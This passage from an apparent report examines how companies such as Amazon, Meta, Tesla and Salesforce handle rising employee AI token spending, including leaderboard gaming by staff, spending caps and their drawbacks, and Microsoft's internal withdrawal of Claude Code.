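Amazon had the same problem with Kirorank, a ranking that scored staff by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Some employees raised their rank by having agents do pointless tasks, and Amazon paid for the computing. Amazon closed the ranking in May. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees the ranking had raised costs and asked them, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using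 AI." 404 Media reported that Amazon's official announcement gave another reason, which was that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI.

Amazon also said that a group of employees had built the ranking and that it was never an approved tool. According to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several still thought managers were watching. One employee admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

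Roytburg connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Token counts are especially easy to inflate because an agent can run all night without supervision. Amazon now counts engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. That count is harder to fake, although someone has to decide what is useful. Amazon also wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, which a developer could do by asking one trivial question a week.

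Fortune (2026) estimated that the top user's tokens at Meta, where an employee's dashboard set off the competition to use the most tokens described earlier, could have cost more than $1.4 million over 30 days at $5 per million tokens. Caching probably made the true cost much lower, but it would still have been very high.

In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees that its internal AI use was on course to cost billions of dollars in 2026, according to The Decoder. Meta had in effect let staff compete over token use, but it said individuals and teams had been unable to see or control their own consumption. It planned to introduce budgets in 2027, along with a central dashboard and automatic alerts.

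### How caps and allowances go wrong

A low cap mostly affects the people who use AI most, and some of them may be a company's most productive employees. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. Bosworth advised continuing, with "no limit". If an engineer costs $300,000 a year and uses another $300,000 in tokens, the company breaks even when the engineer's work doubles in value. Uber's original cap would have allowed $36,000 a year across two tools, which would have been a costly mistake for such an engineer if Bosworth is even roughly right. But his estimate is one executive's impression of one engineer, and token use alone would not have distinguished that engineer from employees who used tokens to raise their rank on Meta's dashboard.

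Some companies set limits far below what their staff already used. At the aerospace manufacturer, some heavy users spent their monthly $250 in four days, and at first they had no way to ask for more. The head of AI at a finance company with about 2,000 employees told Gergely that staff used up $100 limits in three to five working days. The company was moving to a shared pool that heavy users could draw on. Engineers at Tesla had often used thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week before the $200 limit took effect on 6 July. Someone who had been spending $2,000 a week would have to cut that by 90% or get approval.

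A strict cap can also waste money the company has spent. If the 50-round agent on Opus 5.5 reaches its owner's limit after round 40, the company has spent $1.21 of the $1.61 a full run costs and may have nothing usable. It makes more sense to let running tasks finish and block new ones. A cybersecurity company interviewed by Huang and colleagues sets guidelines of $800 a month for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff. A manager talks to anyone who exceeds them, but nobody is cut off.

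Employees can also get around a cap by using tools that don't count towards it, as those who drafted their ideas in Microsoft's Copilot did. That may save money if the company pays a flat fee for Copilot anyway. But the records leave out part of the work, so the metered tool appears to do the whole job for less. Personal AI accounts would be a more serious problem, because the company could lose track of its data as well as its costs.

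An allowance can even increase spending if managers treat it as a target. In April, Wccftech's *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don't Use Enough AI* (2026) relayed an anecdote that some Apple teams had a budget of around $300 a day for Anthropic's models, and that the company was singling out low use. Gamereactor's *Rumour* added that teams that fell far short of the budget reportedly had more of their requests denied. Apple hasn't confirmed any of this. If the reports are right, the incentive is similar to the one that leads offices to spend leftover budget at the end of the year. Companies can weaken it by not basing next year's allowance on this year's use.

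### Little evidence on output

There is very little evidence on how caps affect the amount or quality of work. The most direct claim comes from Salesforce, where one team tried the limits before the rest of the staff. Milano wrote in the memo that by the second month the team was well under budget "with no drop in output". The company was announcing a policy to the people it would affect, and neither Business of GTM nor IT之家 reports how the company measured output. Two months is also too short to notice some kinds of harm, such as software faults that customers find later. The trial probably took place in the autumn, when falling token prices would have reduced the team's spending even if its members had changed nothing.

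Companies could certainly cut some of their AI spending. EntelligenceAI, a start-up that combined data on more than 2,000 companies that use advanced AI coding tools, found that only 18% of their token spending led to software that reached users, Hindustan Times reported. The other 82% is not all waste, because programmers have always written tests and prototypes that never reach a customer. A spending cap limits useful experiments as well as needless agents.

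About half of the people at 15 companies who spoke to Gergely in the spring said their employers had decided not to restrict spending, even though it was rising fast, and were starting to measure results instead. Most of those companies had briefly considered restrictions but rejected them because they didn't yet know how much the best tools improved productivity. That is reasonable for a start-up with seven developers but harder to defend at a company with thousands, where a few months of unrestricted use during the measuring can cost millions of dollars.

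Companies can also reduce spending without a cap. A software company with about 2,000 employees told Gergely that changing the default model cut its costs by 30%. The Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’* reports that spending at Workato, a software company with 1,300 employees, rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic moved it to token-based pricing in May. Its chief information officer, Carter Busse, chose not to restrict access. Instead, he used the company's twice-weekly AI training sessions to teach staff how to save money, such as by starting with older, cheaper models. Neither company gave evidence of how the quality of work changed.

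A company could run an experiment to test whether its cap limits how much acceptable work employees complete. It could double the allowance for a random half of the employees who reach the cap, then compare the two halves' work over three months. Comparing employees who reach the cap with those who don't would be misleading, because the heavy users probably differ in their jobs and skills. If the extra allowance made no difference, the company could keep the cap with more confidence.

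### Microsoft's withdrawal of Claude Code

Some restrictions have little to do with saving money. Microsoft's stated reason for withdrawing Claude Code from some of its developers was standardisation, not cost. Rajesh Jha, who runs the group, told staff that the alternative, GitHub's Copilot CLI, was "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft may discontinue Claude Code internally*. Microsoft owns GitHub, so its developers' growing preference for a competitor's product would be awkward even if both tools cost the same.

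Cost may still have been a factor. Sources told The Verge that dropping the licences would reduce expenses just as Microsoft's financial year ended on 30 June, The Decoder reported. Both explanations could be true, but the one about cost comes from unnamed sources, while the other is Microsoft's stated reason. ITPro nevertheless wrote that Microsoft had removed access "over costs", and Financial Express listed the decision alongside Uber's cap as an example of companies struggling with AI bills.

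Even the size of any saving is uncertain, because developers who switch to Copilot CLI still use computing power that someone has to pay for. A company that makes a change like this could still be counted in Cloudera's 89%.
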